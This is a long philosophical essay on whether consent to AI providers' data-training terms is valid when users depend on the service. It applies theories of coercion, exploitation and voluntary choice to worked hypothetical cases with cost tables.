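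Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, thinks most of this literature is wrong to focus on the victim's options rather than on what the coercer does. In his view, one party coerces another by creating or using a large difference in power to constrain what the other can do. His central cases are force, imprisonment and threats of them. On this account, a police officer who orders a gunman to stop is using the same technique as the gunman, whether or not anyone has violated a right.

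Anderson also points out that giving in may not end the coercer's power, and may even strengthen it. The baseline tests don't account for this because they assess one proposal at a time. If Ben accepts a new term this year, he will be just as dependent next year, and the provider will have learned that he accepts new terms rather than leaving.

Losing an account is much less severe than imprisonment, though. Anderson suggests that the power to exclude people from banking and credit might count, especially when a few institutions hold it and act together. The power to exclude people from AI could become similar, but it isn't yet for Ben, who has a rival service worth $340 a month to him. Anderson also doesn't claim that his approach settles which agreements are valid. He accepts that contract law and marriage law have their own rules about this, and that applying them takes moral or legal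 judgement.

Garnett keeps something from both sides by distinguishing two uses of "coercion". The word sometimes names a wrong, which makes consent invalid, and sometimes names a bad, which is living under someone else's will. He thinks that a person in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000 may suffer the bad without the wrong, because the buyer doesn't owe them any money. Similarly, a user's life may go worse because one company controls a tool their livelihood depends on, even if their consent to the company's terms is valid.

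### Need alone, and need that the provider created

Feinberg's account does not easily explain why a patient who will die without an operation can validly consent to it. She must accept the surgeon's proposal or suffer an unacceptable consequence, which is how Feinberg describes a coercive offer. Under the baseline tests, her consent is valid because, if she refuses, the surgeon leaves her no worse off than she already was.

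If a patient's need for surgery made her consent invalid, it is hard to see why the surgeon should have to respect her refusal. This is a problem for the possible reply that her consent is invalid but the surgeon may operate anyway because the surgery is good for her.

The surgery argument is limited because the patient wants the operation itself, whereas Ben wants the assistant and puts up with the training clause to get it. A closer parallel would be a surgeon who operates only on patients who let the hospital sell a video of the procedure. In Garnett's private pharmacist case, the customer who pays $50 for urgent medicine has no complaint, so need doesn't automatically invalidate consent to such a condition. Feinberg's millionaire case suggests that some conditions are still objectionable. Whether a condition can be unfair enough to invalidate consent is a question about exploitation,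 while the welfare-based account addresses whether the person's options are good enough.

Critics of AI companies could instead reply that a surgeon finds the patient already ill, while a provider creates the need it exploits. Anderson similarly distinguishes finding someone in a hole from digging the hole and pushing them in. If a surgeon poisoned a patient to get her business, her agreement to the operation would not entitle him to a fee. But a surgeon can also create dependence by being so good that patients won't go to anyone else, and nobody should object to that. Most of Ben's dependence is of this kind.

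A provider that stops users from taking their data with them is closer to the poisoner. Suppose $500 of Ben's $900 switching cost exists only because his provider blocks exports. Without the block, his first-year exit cost would be $1,120 instead of $1,620. If a new term costs him $200 a year, he will accept it with or without the block. If the term costs him $1,300, he will accept it only because of the block, and his acceptance looks much more like Q's agreement to work in the kidnapper's factory. A provider's past misconduct therefore matters to the validity of consent when the user would have refused if the misconduct hadn't happened.

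Chloe's case is harder. If she refuses her companion app's terms, she loses $1,800 a year of value and suffers distress that she puts at $200. Had she never installed the app, she would have had neither the value nor the distress. So only $200 of her $2,000 exit cost would leave her worse off than if she had never started. The provider is responsible for that $200 only if it caused her attachment by means she could reasonably complain about, such as a chatbot that makes her feel guilty for saying goodbye. If Chloe has lost friends because she spent her evenings with the app, this calculation understates how much worse off she would be, because her life would have been better without the app than she now thinks.

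The provider's intentions may matter too. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who each offer a defendant a lighter charge in a plea bargain. One brought the heavier charge because he believed he could prove it, and thought of the bargain afterwards. The other had a weak case and brought the heavier charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, though he is unsure whether intention always matters. Similarly, a company might make a companion warm because people enjoy warmth, or to impose worse terms once leaving has become painful. Users usually cannot tell which, but the company's internal documents might show it.

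### Dev and his university

Dev relies on the assistant because of his university's rule. Whether this dependence affects the permission he gives the provider depends first on whether the university is wronging him.

Pressure can be very strong and still be legitimate. Millum's example is Flora, who tells her boyfriend Ivan to pay some rent or she will leave him. Ivan might mind this more than a threat to break his nose, but Flora has a right to leave, so the money he gives her is hers. A university may likewise fail students who don't do the set work, and it usually has the authority to choose the tools. On that basis, Dev validly consents to whatever processing the assistant needs to answer him. Using his data to train models is different, because it serves the provider and has little to do with the course. A university probably doesn't have the authority to make a degree depend on giving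 a company material for its models. So Dev's consent may be valid for some clauses and not others.

Even if the university's pressure is illegitimate as far as training is concerned, the provider could still say that it never threatened Dev. *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch 2024) illustrates the problem with three cases in which a thug threatens to beat a man up. In the first, the man pays the thug to leave him alone, and the thug has no right to the money. In the second, the man hires a bodyguard, who has clearly earned his fee. In the third, the thug orders the man to pay a bystander who knows nothing about the threat, and here our intuitions are less clear. It would be disastrous to hold that any background injustice invalidates consent, because hardly any consent in the real world would then be valid.

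Enoch's solution is that people always consent to one thing rather than another. The man consents to paying rather than being beaten, but not to paying rather than keeping his money in safety. Which comparison matters depends on what he is entitled to, and from whom. The thug cannot appeal to the man's consent because he owes him safety without payment, but the bodyguard can because he doesn't owe him free protection.

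Dev consents to training rather than failing, but not to training rather than passing without it. If his university owes him the chance to pass without it, the university cannot defend itself by saying that he agreed. The provider could, if it knew nothing of the rule, but Enoch thinks that knowledge makes a difference. A bystander who knows about the thug should take the money only to keep the man safe, and should return it when the danger has passed if that is no great burden. A recipient who is working with the thug is in no better position than the thug. A provider that sells a university a campus licence for a compulsory course knows that the students cannot refuse, and one that lobbied for the course to be compulsory would be like the recipient who is working with the thug.

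Millum reaches a similar conclusion by another route. He thinks that a third party's illegitimate threat always invalidates consent if it is strong enough to control the decision. He argues that a person who innocently receives money under such a threat should return it when the victim asks. But the person who receives invalid consent may sometimes still act on it. For example, if a thug threatens to beat a woman up unless she gets a tattoo, and she begs a tattooist for one, the tattooist may give it to her. Millum thinks the recipient may proceed if this is a reasonable joint decision, meaning one they would reach if each took the other's position as seriously as their own. Proceeding is wrong when the recipient has an easy alternative that the victim would prefer.

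Dev would prefer the assistant without the training. Leaving one student's conversations out of the training data costs the provider little, and Kane notes that universities are already negotiating such exclusions. So the provider should let him use the assistant without training on what he writes. If the exclusion were expensive, the answer might change. In another of Millum's cases, a woman must sell her bicycle for $100 or be beaten. The buyer may go ahead because he needs a bicycle to get to work and cannot afford to give her the money without getting the bicycle in return.

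Not everyone agrees that Dev's consent is in doubt. Miller and Wertheimer think that consent given under a third party's threat can be valid even when the party receiving the consent knows about the threat. Millum cites psychiatrists who compare a family's pressure on a patient to the pain of appendicitis, a fact the patient has to take into account. That comparison leaves out the option of not exploiting the pressure. Dev's provider has this option because it can change a setting so that the university's rule has no bearing on training, whereas a surgeon cannot make the appendicitis irrelevant.

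The provider should do this early. Millum is unsure whether someone who innocently received the money and then spent it has to repay it. A model that has already learned from Dev's essays is a lot like spent money, because their influence is so hard to remove.

### Ben's new terms

Ben's provider promised in its old terms not to train on his conversations, but its new terms require him to allow it. He can accept or close his account. He values the harm from training, mostly the risk to his clients' code, at $200 a year, which lowers the service's value to him from $4,800 a year to $4,600. If he leaves, he gets $4,080 of value from the rival in the first year, minus $900 for switching, which leaves $3,180. The table compares both choices with three possible baselines.

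| Baseline | Its value to Ben, first year | If he accepts | If he refuses | Threat or offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI service at all | $0 | $4,600 better | $3,180 better | Offer |
| Leaving now | $3,180 | $1,420 better | No change | Offer |
| The old terms | $4,800 | $200 worse | $1,620 worse | Threat |

The first baseline is too generous to the provider, because it credits one company with everything that AI does for Ben, including what its competitors would do. Of the other two, leaving now is the right baseline if the provider is free to stop serving him, and the old terms are right if he is entitled to them.

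This question arises under each of the theories. Nozick's rule would pick the old terms, because Ben prefers them, but it would also count every price rise as a threat. The statistical baseline depends on who makes the prediction. Ben may have expected the old terms to last, but all six services that Pandit and colleagues studied reserve the right to change their terms on 30 days' notice, so a user who had read the contract would expect changes.

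Zimmerman's account looks more promising, since the provider itself removed Ben from an obviously feasible situation that he strongly prefers. But Zimmerman discusses a case with the same structure. A man steals one of P's many cars and comes to depend on it for his living. Years later P finds the car, takes it back, and offers to return it if the man does a moderately disagreeable task. P has deprived him of something he needs, but the car was P's. Zimmerman is "just not sure" whether this offer is coercive. Ben has stolen nothing, but we still cannot say whether the provider has taken something from him until we know whether he was entitled to keep the old terms.

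Enoch contrasts a drug company that charges for a medicine with a thief who steals the medicine from a patient and then charges for its return. The patient needs the medicine equally badly and pays for it in both cases. Ben's provider is like the thief if Ben has a claim to the old terms, and like the drug company if he doesn't.

A promise could give Ben a claim to the old terms. Suppose the provider advertised that it would never train on customers' code, and Ben chose it over the rival for that reason. He would then have spent hours setting it up because of a promise the provider now wants to withdraw. Payment could also give him a claim for a limited time. If he has paid for a year and six months remain, the new terms are a threat for those six months and an offer afterwards. But a provider doesn't have to serve anyone on the same terms forever, and Ben accepted a contract with a clause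 allowing changes. That clause counts against him, though not very heavily, because he agreed to it before anyone had written the new terms.

Ben's claim is strongest for conversations he wrote under the old terms, because the provider received them on the condition that it would not train on them. If it now said it would train on them unless he closed his account by March, it would be threatening to break that condition, even if he had no right to keep the old terms in the future.

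Even if Ben is entitled to the old terms, Wertheimer's second condition must also hold, which is that he has no reasonable choice but to give in. Compared with what he is entitled to, refusing would cost him $1,620 and accepting would cost him $200. Zimmerman doubts that anyone can say exactly how large such a gap has to be. He is unsure whether someone is coerced if they pay $199 to stop a threat to ruin their $200 blazer. Ben's gap of $1,420 is much larger, and a freelancer on a tight budget could hardly ignore it. Kiener adds that consent given under threat may still be valid if the person could escape the threat in some other way or claim compensation afterwards. So if Ben could refuse, complain and get his $1,620 back, his acceptance would probably be valid. If he has no such remedy, his acceptance is invalid and the provider has no permission to train on what he writes.

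If Ben isn't entitled to the old terms, his acceptance passes the baseline test, however annoyed he is. So does the acceptance of a programmer with the same needs who signs up on the day the terms change. Both services take her equally long to set up, so she gains $520 a year by choosing this provider over the rival, and she has lost nothing. The same clause can therefore bind her but not Ben, because the provider made a promise only to him. This test also gives providers a reason to promise as little as possible, since a company that reserves the right to change everything cannot easily threaten its users in the moral sense, no matter how much they come to need it.

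## Tests that ask how well the user fares

On a welfare-based account, we judge whether the options are good enough for the person who has to choose between them. Baseline tests only measure whether someone is better or worse off than at a reference point. Comparing Ben's new terms with his old ones shows that he loses $200 a year, but not whether either set of terms is any good. If a provider has offered the same poor deal from the beginning, it has taken nothing away from its users, so their consent will normally pass a baseline test.

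### Having a choice and making one

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon first set out the theory behind this account in *The Significance of Choice* (1986). His later essay *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) opens with someone rushing to meet a deadline when a software update interrupts them. They click "Agree" without reading the terms, then wonder whether they have given Bill Gates half their income for life.

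On what Scanlon calls the will-based view, consent changes people's rights because it expresses their will, so a clause in a software update that gives something to Gates doesn't bind a user who never meant to give him anything. But Scanlon thinks this view fails in other cases. Suppose a gym is closing and warns its members that it will give anything left in the lockers to charity after 1 April. One member means to fetch his shoes and tennis racquet, but forgets. He never decided to give them up, yet the owners may dispose of them, because he had the choice of collecting them. A climber who signs a waiver without reading it, because he is busy impressing someone, may also have no complaint if he should reasonably have understood what it was. In both cases the person had a choice under good enough conditions, and it doesn't matter that they never consciously made one. The Gates clause still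 isn't binding, since nobody has reason to expect one like it in a software update.

Scanlon gives at least three reasons for wanting outcomes to depend on our choices. A choice has instrumental value when it makes a good result more likely, as when diners order their own food. It has representative value when the result expresses the person who chose it, as a present does. It has symbolic value when losing it would mark someone as incompetent, which is why teenagers mind if their mothers pick their clothes.

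Whether a choice is worth having depends on the circumstances. Diners who can't read the menu may do better if someone else orders, and people who decide badly when drunk may be better off without the choice. Online, a setting that controls training use is worth having if users can find it and roughly understand it, but the chance to negotiate the wording of a liability clause would be useless to most people.

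Scanlon still leaves room for explicit consent when the stakes are very high, as in marriage or giving away a fortune, because people may not be protected well enough without a conscious and deliberate act. So someone who talks to a companion app about their health has a stronger claim to be asked separately and explicitly about training on their data than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

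### Grindr and the limits of the consent model

Wolmarans and Voorhoeve apply Scanlon's theory to social networks. They argue that a network gains permission to process people's data by giving them sufficiently valuable opportunities to trade that data for the service. In their view, autonomous consent, which meets all the standard conditions, isn't necessary, and they have three objections to relying on it.

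Requiring that users understand the terms would burden them, because a provider would have to check their understanding, perhaps by questioning them. Questions hard enough to prove understanding would shut out people with less education or less practice at tests, even if the service would do them a lot of good. Others would reasonably resent the time it took. Questions also wouldn't help people who have no settled view of what their privacy is worth, and whose choices change with the way a company frames the options.

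The consent model also leaves out how good the terms are. In 2018, Grindr, the largest social network for LGBT+ people, was found to be selling data on its users' HIV status, sexual preferences and location. Nobody could refuse the sale and keep using the service. A single user had no bargaining power either, because one person's data is worth little until a company combines it with everyone else's. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve don't think Grindr coerced anyone, since people who went without it were no worse off than they had a right to be. They still object to the terms, because Grindr could have left HIV status out of the sale by default and had many other ways to make money.

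Finally, individual consent doesn't account for effects on other people. Shared data can help outsiders, for example when health authorities track flu through people's searches. It can also harm them, and many data trades that each look harmless can together concentrate political power in a few firms. A company could therefore satisfy every one of its users and still harm others.

Wolmarans and Voorhoeve set no fixed level at which options count as "sufficiently valuable". The level depends partly on what the provider would lose by improving the options, and they give users' interests extra weight because users are the weaker party. So their account also has a reference point, which is what the provider could reasonably have offered. A company cannot lower that reference point by promising its users less, as it can under the moral baseline test.

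Under their account, companies must in some ways do more than under the consent model. Facebook's internal research suggested that Instagram made some young women feel worse about their bodies. When critics asked why it had not disclosed this, the company replied that the research wasn't advanced enough. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve think that a company with so much data about its users probably has a duty to do better research. By the same reasoning, the provider of Chloe's app should find out whether its heaviest users benefit from it. But users have to do less under this account. If the terms are good and the risks small, a user who ticks the box out of habit may give the company all the permission it needs, so it may not matter that Ana read nothing.

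### People who choose badly

Scanlon evaluates options by how well a generic user would do with them, because he thinks it would be too demanding to allow for everyone's peculiarities. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve argue that a generic standard is unfair to those who choose worse, since people aren't fully responsible for how well they choose. Most people may not mind targeted advertising as a default, but it could show casino ads to a recovering gambler.

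One proposal is to value a person's options by what the person can achieve with them, taking into account how likely they are to pick the better ones. On this view, an excellent option that someone will almost certainly overlook adds very little. An opt-out three menus deep is therefore worth less than the same opt-out on the sign-up page, even though both give users the same formal right.

### Choosing because nothing else is acceptable

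Serena Olsaretti's theory of voluntary choice sets a fixed minimum. As Colburn (2008) explains in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, people act non-voluntarily when they do something because they have no acceptable alternative. In Olsaretti's example, Daisy stays in her city only because she would die in the desert around it. She stays non-voluntarily, even though nobody is stopping her and she is free to leave. Wendy's city has a fence that nobody can cross, so she isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes living there.

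Olsaretti judges alternatives by an objective standard of well-being. Otherwise a party guest who drinks champagne because he thinks no other drink is acceptable would be drinking it non-voluntarily. Colburn adds that an alternative is unacceptable only if it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to bear the loss, and that we must judge it on its own merits. The rival service is worth $340 a month to Ben, and it is not unacceptable just because his present one is better, so he accepts the new terms voluntarily. Dev's alternative is to fail his course, which may well be an unacceptable loss. He accepts non-voluntarily if avoiding that loss is his only reason, but not if he would have chosen the assistant anyway.

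People's beliefs about their options also matter. In one of Colburn's cases, a bank manager opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. She acts non-voluntarily because she thinks she will die if she refuses. Olsaretti, in a reply with the same title, accepts that beliefs matter but asks whether only some kinds of belief should count. If Chloe sincerely believes she couldn't cope without her companion, her acceptance may be non-voluntary even if she would be fine within a month. An app that acts hurt when she says goodbye encourages that belief.

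Olsaretti's theory is about when we can hold people responsible for the consequences of their choices. As a theory of valid consent, it would wrongly invalidate the surgical patient's consent, which is non-voluntary. Perhaps a non-voluntary acceptance can permit what the user needs done without making them bear extra burdens that benefit only the provider. That would again allow the provider to answer Dev's questions but not to train on his essays.

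### What people would want to be paid

To apply a welfare-based account, we need to know what a service is worth to the people who use it. Economists often measure this by asking how much money people would want to give it up. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked each of 1,908 American users of generative AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). They estimated that the average user would want $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025.

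The median valuation was only about $11.40, up from $3.39, so half of users would give up AI for a month for that amount or less, while 12% of respondents refused even $500. The average may be too low because it caps valuations at $500. People who used the tools regularly had median valuations about $37 higher than infrequent users. Ana, who values her chatbot at $60 a month, is well above the median. In *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that updates these estimates, David Nguyen puts the total value to American users at $183 billion a year in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly after March.

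These numbers measure how much people depend on AI in general, not on a particular company. Ben would want at least $400 to go without any AI for a month, but only about $60 to use the rival that month, if switching were free. The answers are also hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the numbers leave out some possible harms, including digital addiction and loss of expertise.

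### Why the payment can overstate the benefit

Experiments with social media, some using real payments, show that such valuations can be misleading. In a randomised study from 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The break raised an overall index of their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement, and lowered the value they put on Facebook afterwards. These people had wanted money to give up something that was making them slightly less happy. This could be rational, because people also use Facebook for news and to hear about events, but the lower valuations after the break suggest that some had overestimated how much they would miss it.

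Poor self-control is one possible reason. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults and published in 2022. They paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, and were still using social media for 12 fewer minutes a day six weeks after the payments ended, which is evidence of habit. Others could set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89% used the limits, and on average people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

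Using an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems caused 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The resulting loss was only about $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is roughly $80 a year or 27 cents per hour of overuse. The loss is presumably small because many of the extra minutes were nearly worth it to participants. They point out that people can use something more than they would like and still get a lot out of it.

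Participants varied widely around these averages, however. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If Chloe's behaviour overstates the value of her app by hundreds of dollars a year, her case is much more extreme than the average participant's.

People may also want a large payment to give up a product because everyone else is still using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while others kept theirs, and Instagram users wanted $47. But TikTok users would have paid an average of $28, and Instagram users $10, for a deactivation that included all the participating students at their university. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok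 users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed.

When Bursztyn and colleagues asked about navigation apps instead, people still valued them after accounting for other users, so the result doesn't just reflect how they asked the question. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about social media. Users of AI assistants have less reason to fear missing out, because an assistant works equally well if none of their friends has one. But part of the $400 a month that Ben's assistant is worth to him may come from keeping up with other programmers who use one, and he would lose that part only if he gave up his assistant and they kept theirs.

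The payment a dependent user would demand to give up a service can reflect the pain of leaving, habit and the disadvantage of being the only one to quit, as well as the good the service does. People also tend to demand more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it. But the payment can also understate the service's value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that giving up AI for a year may be more than twelve times as bad as giving it up for a month, and someone who has never depended on a tool may underestimate how useful it would become.

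### Chloe's figures

Chloe's companion app has always trained on its users' conversations and offers no way to opt out. Suppose this training costs her $1,200 a year, because she tells the app things about her family and her health that she badly wants to keep private. Her behaviour suggests that the app is worth $1,800 a year to her before we count that cost. But when she thinks calmly, away from the app, she values it at $900. She believes the difference is habit.

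| First year | By her behaviour | By her considered judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the app | $1,800 | $900 |
| Cost of training use | −$1,200 | −$1,200 |
| Result if she stays | $600 | −$300 |
| Result if she leaves (distress) | −$200 | −$200 |
| Better choice | Stay, by $800 | Leave, by $100 |

Under the baseline tests, there is little wrong with her consent. The terms haven't changed, the provider never promised to leave her conversations alone, and she had no right to the app. But by her own considered judgement, both of her current options leave her worse off than if she had never installed it, even though her behaviour suggests that accepting was a good decision. Staying becomes worse relative to leaving over time, because the distress of leaving comes only once. Over three years, staying would cost her $900 and leaving would still cost her $200.

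The result depends on her considered judgement and on how much the training costs her. If her considered judgement were above $1,200, she would gain by staying. If it were between $1,000 and $1,200, she would be right to stay now but would have been better off never starting. If the training cost her $200 instead of $1,200, staying would be worth $700 by her considered judgement, so compulsive use wouldn't be enough to make the terms bad.

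If Chloe could refuse training, staying would be worth $900 to her, and the provider would lose one person's conversations as training data. On Wolmarans and Voorhoeve's account, this is a strong reason to think that the present terms don't give the provider permission to train on her conversations. It also matters how the provider lets her refuse. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve give no formula for people who choose badly, but we could weight each outcome by how likely she is to end up with it. If nine in ten people like Chloe stay, her present options are worth 0.9 × (−$300) + 0.1 × (−$200) = −$290. If the provider adds an opt-out that only one in ten of them finds, the value is 0.1 × $900 + 0.9 × (−$290) = −$171. If training is off by default and she leaves it off, the value is $900.

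### Paternalism

Chloe accepted the terms and opens the app most evenings, so it may seem insulting to tell her that her acceptance doesn't count. Scanlon's theory partly supports this complaint, because choices have symbolic value and adults have reason to want others to treat them as competent.

One reply is that the account restricts the provider, not Chloe. She can keep the app and loses only a clause she dislikes. She also judges the deal to be bad herself. The participants who set limits on their phones were in a similar position, and it would be odd to call the tool paternalistic when they were willing to pay for it. Allcott and colleagues favour measures of this kind, partly because needs differ so much. About 42% of their participants did not want to change how much they used their phones.

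Closing the app for Chloe's own good would be paternalistic and might not even help her. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* discusses an argument by Olsaretti based on a hybrid theory of well-being, which holds that an activity benefits people only if they endorse it. Someone who swims in a lake to escape a severe punishment is unlikely to endorse the swim, and so gets little good out of it. If Olsaretti is right, Chloe would probably benefit less from evenings without the app if someone forced them on her, so a welfare-based account already has a reason to leave the decision to her.

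A related worry is that if providers can't rely on bad deals, they may withdraw them, leaving the people who accepted them with nothing. Gauthier, in *Just Bargains*, replies that respect for consent makes sense only if a person's options offer a reasonable prospect of serving their interests. He adds that deals only desperate people accept can affect the terms that others in their position get later. Whether a ban helps depends on what the stronger party would do next. An employer who is forbidden to demand sex in return for a job still needs workers, and so must offer them better terms. Providers of AI assistants seem more likely to act like this employer than to withdraw, since the six companies that Pandit and colleagues studied already serve people who opt out of training. A small companion app that could not survive without the data would be a harder case.

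### Who decides what is good for the user

Chloe's considered judgement may be no more reliable than her behaviour. If she has lost touch with her friends, she may value the app at $900 only because she has stopped imagining anything better. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences, and Emerson's cost reduction is one way they arise. Olsaretti's objective standard avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what Chloe has got used to. When someone's own preferences are unsettled, Wolmarans and Voorhoeve also rely partly on interests most people share, such as controlling who knows about their HIV status.

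But an objective standard can be wrong about a particular person. Someone who is housebound may reasonably value a companion app much more than an outsider would think sensible. A break from the app would be a useful check, as it was for Facebook users, though not a conclusive one. Four weeks may be long enough for Chloe to feel the loss but not to find new company, and people who quit something may persuade themselves they never liked it.

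There is also a practical difficulty, because the provider doesn't know that Chloe's figure is $900. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve hope that companies can use personal data to adapt protections to small groups of users. But the provider would have to analyse Chloe's conversations for signs of loneliness and compulsion, which may be exactly what she doesn't want. It would also have a financial interest in concluding that she was fine. A protective default for everyone needs none of this information, and users who don't mind training on their data lose very little because they can switch it on.

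Finally, a test of how well people fare can miss a wrong that leaves them well off. Ben does well whether he accepts his provider's new terms or leaves, and better terms would add only $200 a year. But if the provider had promised never to train on his code, he would still have a serious complaint. Scanlon can explain why, since he holds that people need to be able to rely on obligations others have undertaken. That reason doesn't depend on how good Ben's options are, so we have to consider what the provider promised him as well as how he fares.

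## Whether an unfair deal makes consent invalid

A provider can keep every promise, leave its users better off and still take too much from them. Philosophers call this exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability for one's own benefit. Many think exploitation wrongs people even if they agreed to the deal and gained from it. That leaves open whether the unfairness invalidates their consent, is a separate wrong even though their consent is valid, or stops being a wrong once they have validly consented.

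### Harmful and mutually beneficial exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves victims worse off than they were and than they had a right to be, from mutually beneficial exploitation. Sex trafficking is an example of harmful exploitation, and the standard example of the mutually beneficial kind is a sweatshop whose workers would earn even less as ragpickers. In both kinds, the exploiter has to gain something. An employer who turns people away because of their race wrongs them, but it would be odd to call this exploitation, because the employer gains nothing.

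Harmful exploitation usually involves fraud or force, so it is easy to explain why it is wrong. It is harder to explain what is wrong with mutually beneficial exploitation, because the victims prefer the deal to no deal. They lose out only compared with a fair deal.

Chloe's companion app leaves her $600 better off in the first year than if she had never installed it, if we go by her behaviour, but $300 worse off if we go by her considered judgement.

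### The price of water in the desert

Perhaps a deal is exploitative when one side takes too much of the gains. Suppose someone would sell a television for $50 or more and a buyer would pay up to $100. At a price of $75, each gains $25. Economists call the total gain, here $50, the social surplus. Suppose an employer gains $10 from each hour of a worker's labour and pays $3, when the worker needs $2 to survive. The employer takes $7 of the $8 surplus, which seems to explain why the wage is unfair.

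But it can't explain every case. A hiker lost in the desert who pays a passing traveller $1,000 for a bottle of water is a standard example of exploitation, yet the hiker gets nearly all the surplus. If staying alive is worth $1 million to the hiker, the traveller gets about 0.1% of the surplus, and an equal split would allow a price of about $500,000.

In his 1996 book *Exploitation*, Wertheimer compared the actual price with the price people would pay in a hypothetical competitive market, without monopolies or the abuse of private information. Water is cheap wherever several sellers compete, so charging a hiker $1,000 for it is unfair however much the hiker gains. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke similarly thought a merchant could charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near famine than in Ostend, because that was the going price in Dunkirk. But he thought a merchant who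 normally sold anchors for £100 could not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000.

Allen Wood thinks the deeper wrong is degradation. "It is degrading to have your weaknesses taken advantage of," he wrote in 1995, and he applies this to sweatshops as well as to rescues. But people often make money from others' weaknesses without degrading them. A traveller who sold the water for $2 would also profit from the hiker's thirst. So it is hard to say when profiting from someone's weakness is degrading without mentioning the price.

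Other philosophers focus on power. In *Exploitation*, Vrousalis (2017) sorts theories into those based on harm and benefit, on respect, and on freedom. His own theory is based on freedom, because he thinks exploiters wrong people by dominating them. In his best-known example, A finds B in a pit, could rescue B without losing anything, and demands an exorbitant price. Vrousalis thinks this is wrong because A uses power over B, not because of how they divide the gains.

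Benjamin Ferguson, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, and the economist Roberto Veneziani reply that coercion, unfairness or B's lack of choice could explain the pit case equally well. They also think Vrousalis's theory, which concerns control over other people's labour, misses cases in which the exploiter takes something else. Data may be one example, since it is far from obvious that confiding in a companion app is labour.

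Mikhail Valdman argues that exploitation means extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. This fits the hiker well, and it explains why Ana, who can leave for $60, has much less to complain about than Ben, even if both face the same clause. Valdman's theory needs a standard for "excessive", and the hypothetical market price could supply one.

### What people count as exploitation

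In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how people use the word "exploitation". They surveyed about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public, who gave more than 23,000 ratings. Each participant read short scenarios about people trading mugs and rated how exploitative each one was, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("maximally").

*How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson 2022) lists 31 scenarios that varied the use of power, the inequality of the gains and whether the two people dealt with each other directly. Some also involved bad luck, unmet basic needs, power that came from an injustice, or disrespect. The researchers registered their design in advance. Everyone first saw two control scenarios, then a random selection of the rest. Members of the public rated ten scenarios, and philosophers could choose to rate ten more.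 The researchers recruited philosophers through blogs and an email to about 2,600 members of leading departments. They paid members of the public £2.50 each through the online platform Prolific, in one wave mainly from the UK and another from the US.

When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority of respondents rated the trade "not at all" exploitative. Ratings rose if one side gained more or if one side had a monopoly. If both were true, ratings rose by more than the two effects added together. Power that came from an injustice made a trade seem especially exploitative, whereas disrespect and bad luck mattered much less. Philosophers and the public agreed on the whole, though philosophers put slightly more weight on power and the public put more on unequal gains and disrespect.

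The researchers also described the political results in *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin. Participants on the left and the right agreed that exploitation involves using power unjustly to gain at someone else's expense. The researchers say this vindicates the left's criticism of economic relations. That claim goes further than the ratings support, because people can agree about what exploitation is and disagree about whether a particular employer or company is guilty of it.

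The results count against Wood's emphasis on disrespect, at least as an account of what people ordinarily mean by exploitation, and fit Valdman's combination of power and excess better. But the scenarios were about mugs, which people don't depend on for their livelihood or for company. The main question was how exploitative a trade was, so the answers don't show whether people think exploitation makes consent invalid.

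### Taking advantage of people who depend on a platform

Susser, in *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, applies these theories to technology companies. He accepts that exploitation can be unfair or degrading, and divides unfairness into two kinds. A deal is procedurally unfair if one side deceives or manipulates the other in reaching it, and substantively unfair if the terms themselves are bad. A sweatshop that is honest about its wages may be only substantively unfair.

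Whether a company exploits people depends on whether they have decent alternatives. Susser thinks the charge of exploitation may be unwarranted for ride-hail drivers who only want extra cash, but fitting for those who live on the income. He also thinks firms such as Uber created some of the need they exploit by using investors' money to undercut competitors until those competitors closed. An AI provider that sold its assistant below cost until its rivals gave up would be doing the same to Ben.

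Susser argues that users must usually accept a service's terms or do without it, and that many need the service for their jobs, studies or social lives. Companies that collect data for advertising take advantage of this dependence. It is less clear who gains. In Shoshana Zuboff's view, the advertising money ultimately comes from users, because firms use predictions about them to sell them things. Tim Hwang argues that the predictions are mostly wrong and the advertisements rarely work. If he is right, users get free services at the advertisers' expense.

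Training use raises the same question. A provider that trains on Ben's code may gain customers because its model improves. Ben gets some of the benefit through a better assistant, but his competitors use it too and may take some of his work.

### Dividing the gains from data

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each let their provider train AI on their data, which costs Ana $10 a year, Ben $200 and Chloe $1,200, and each provider gains $100 a year from keeping its user, after the cost of running the service. The table compares staying with leaving in the first year. Chloe's gain is judged by her behaviour.

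| User | User's gain from staying | Provider's gain | Provider's share | What an equal split would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
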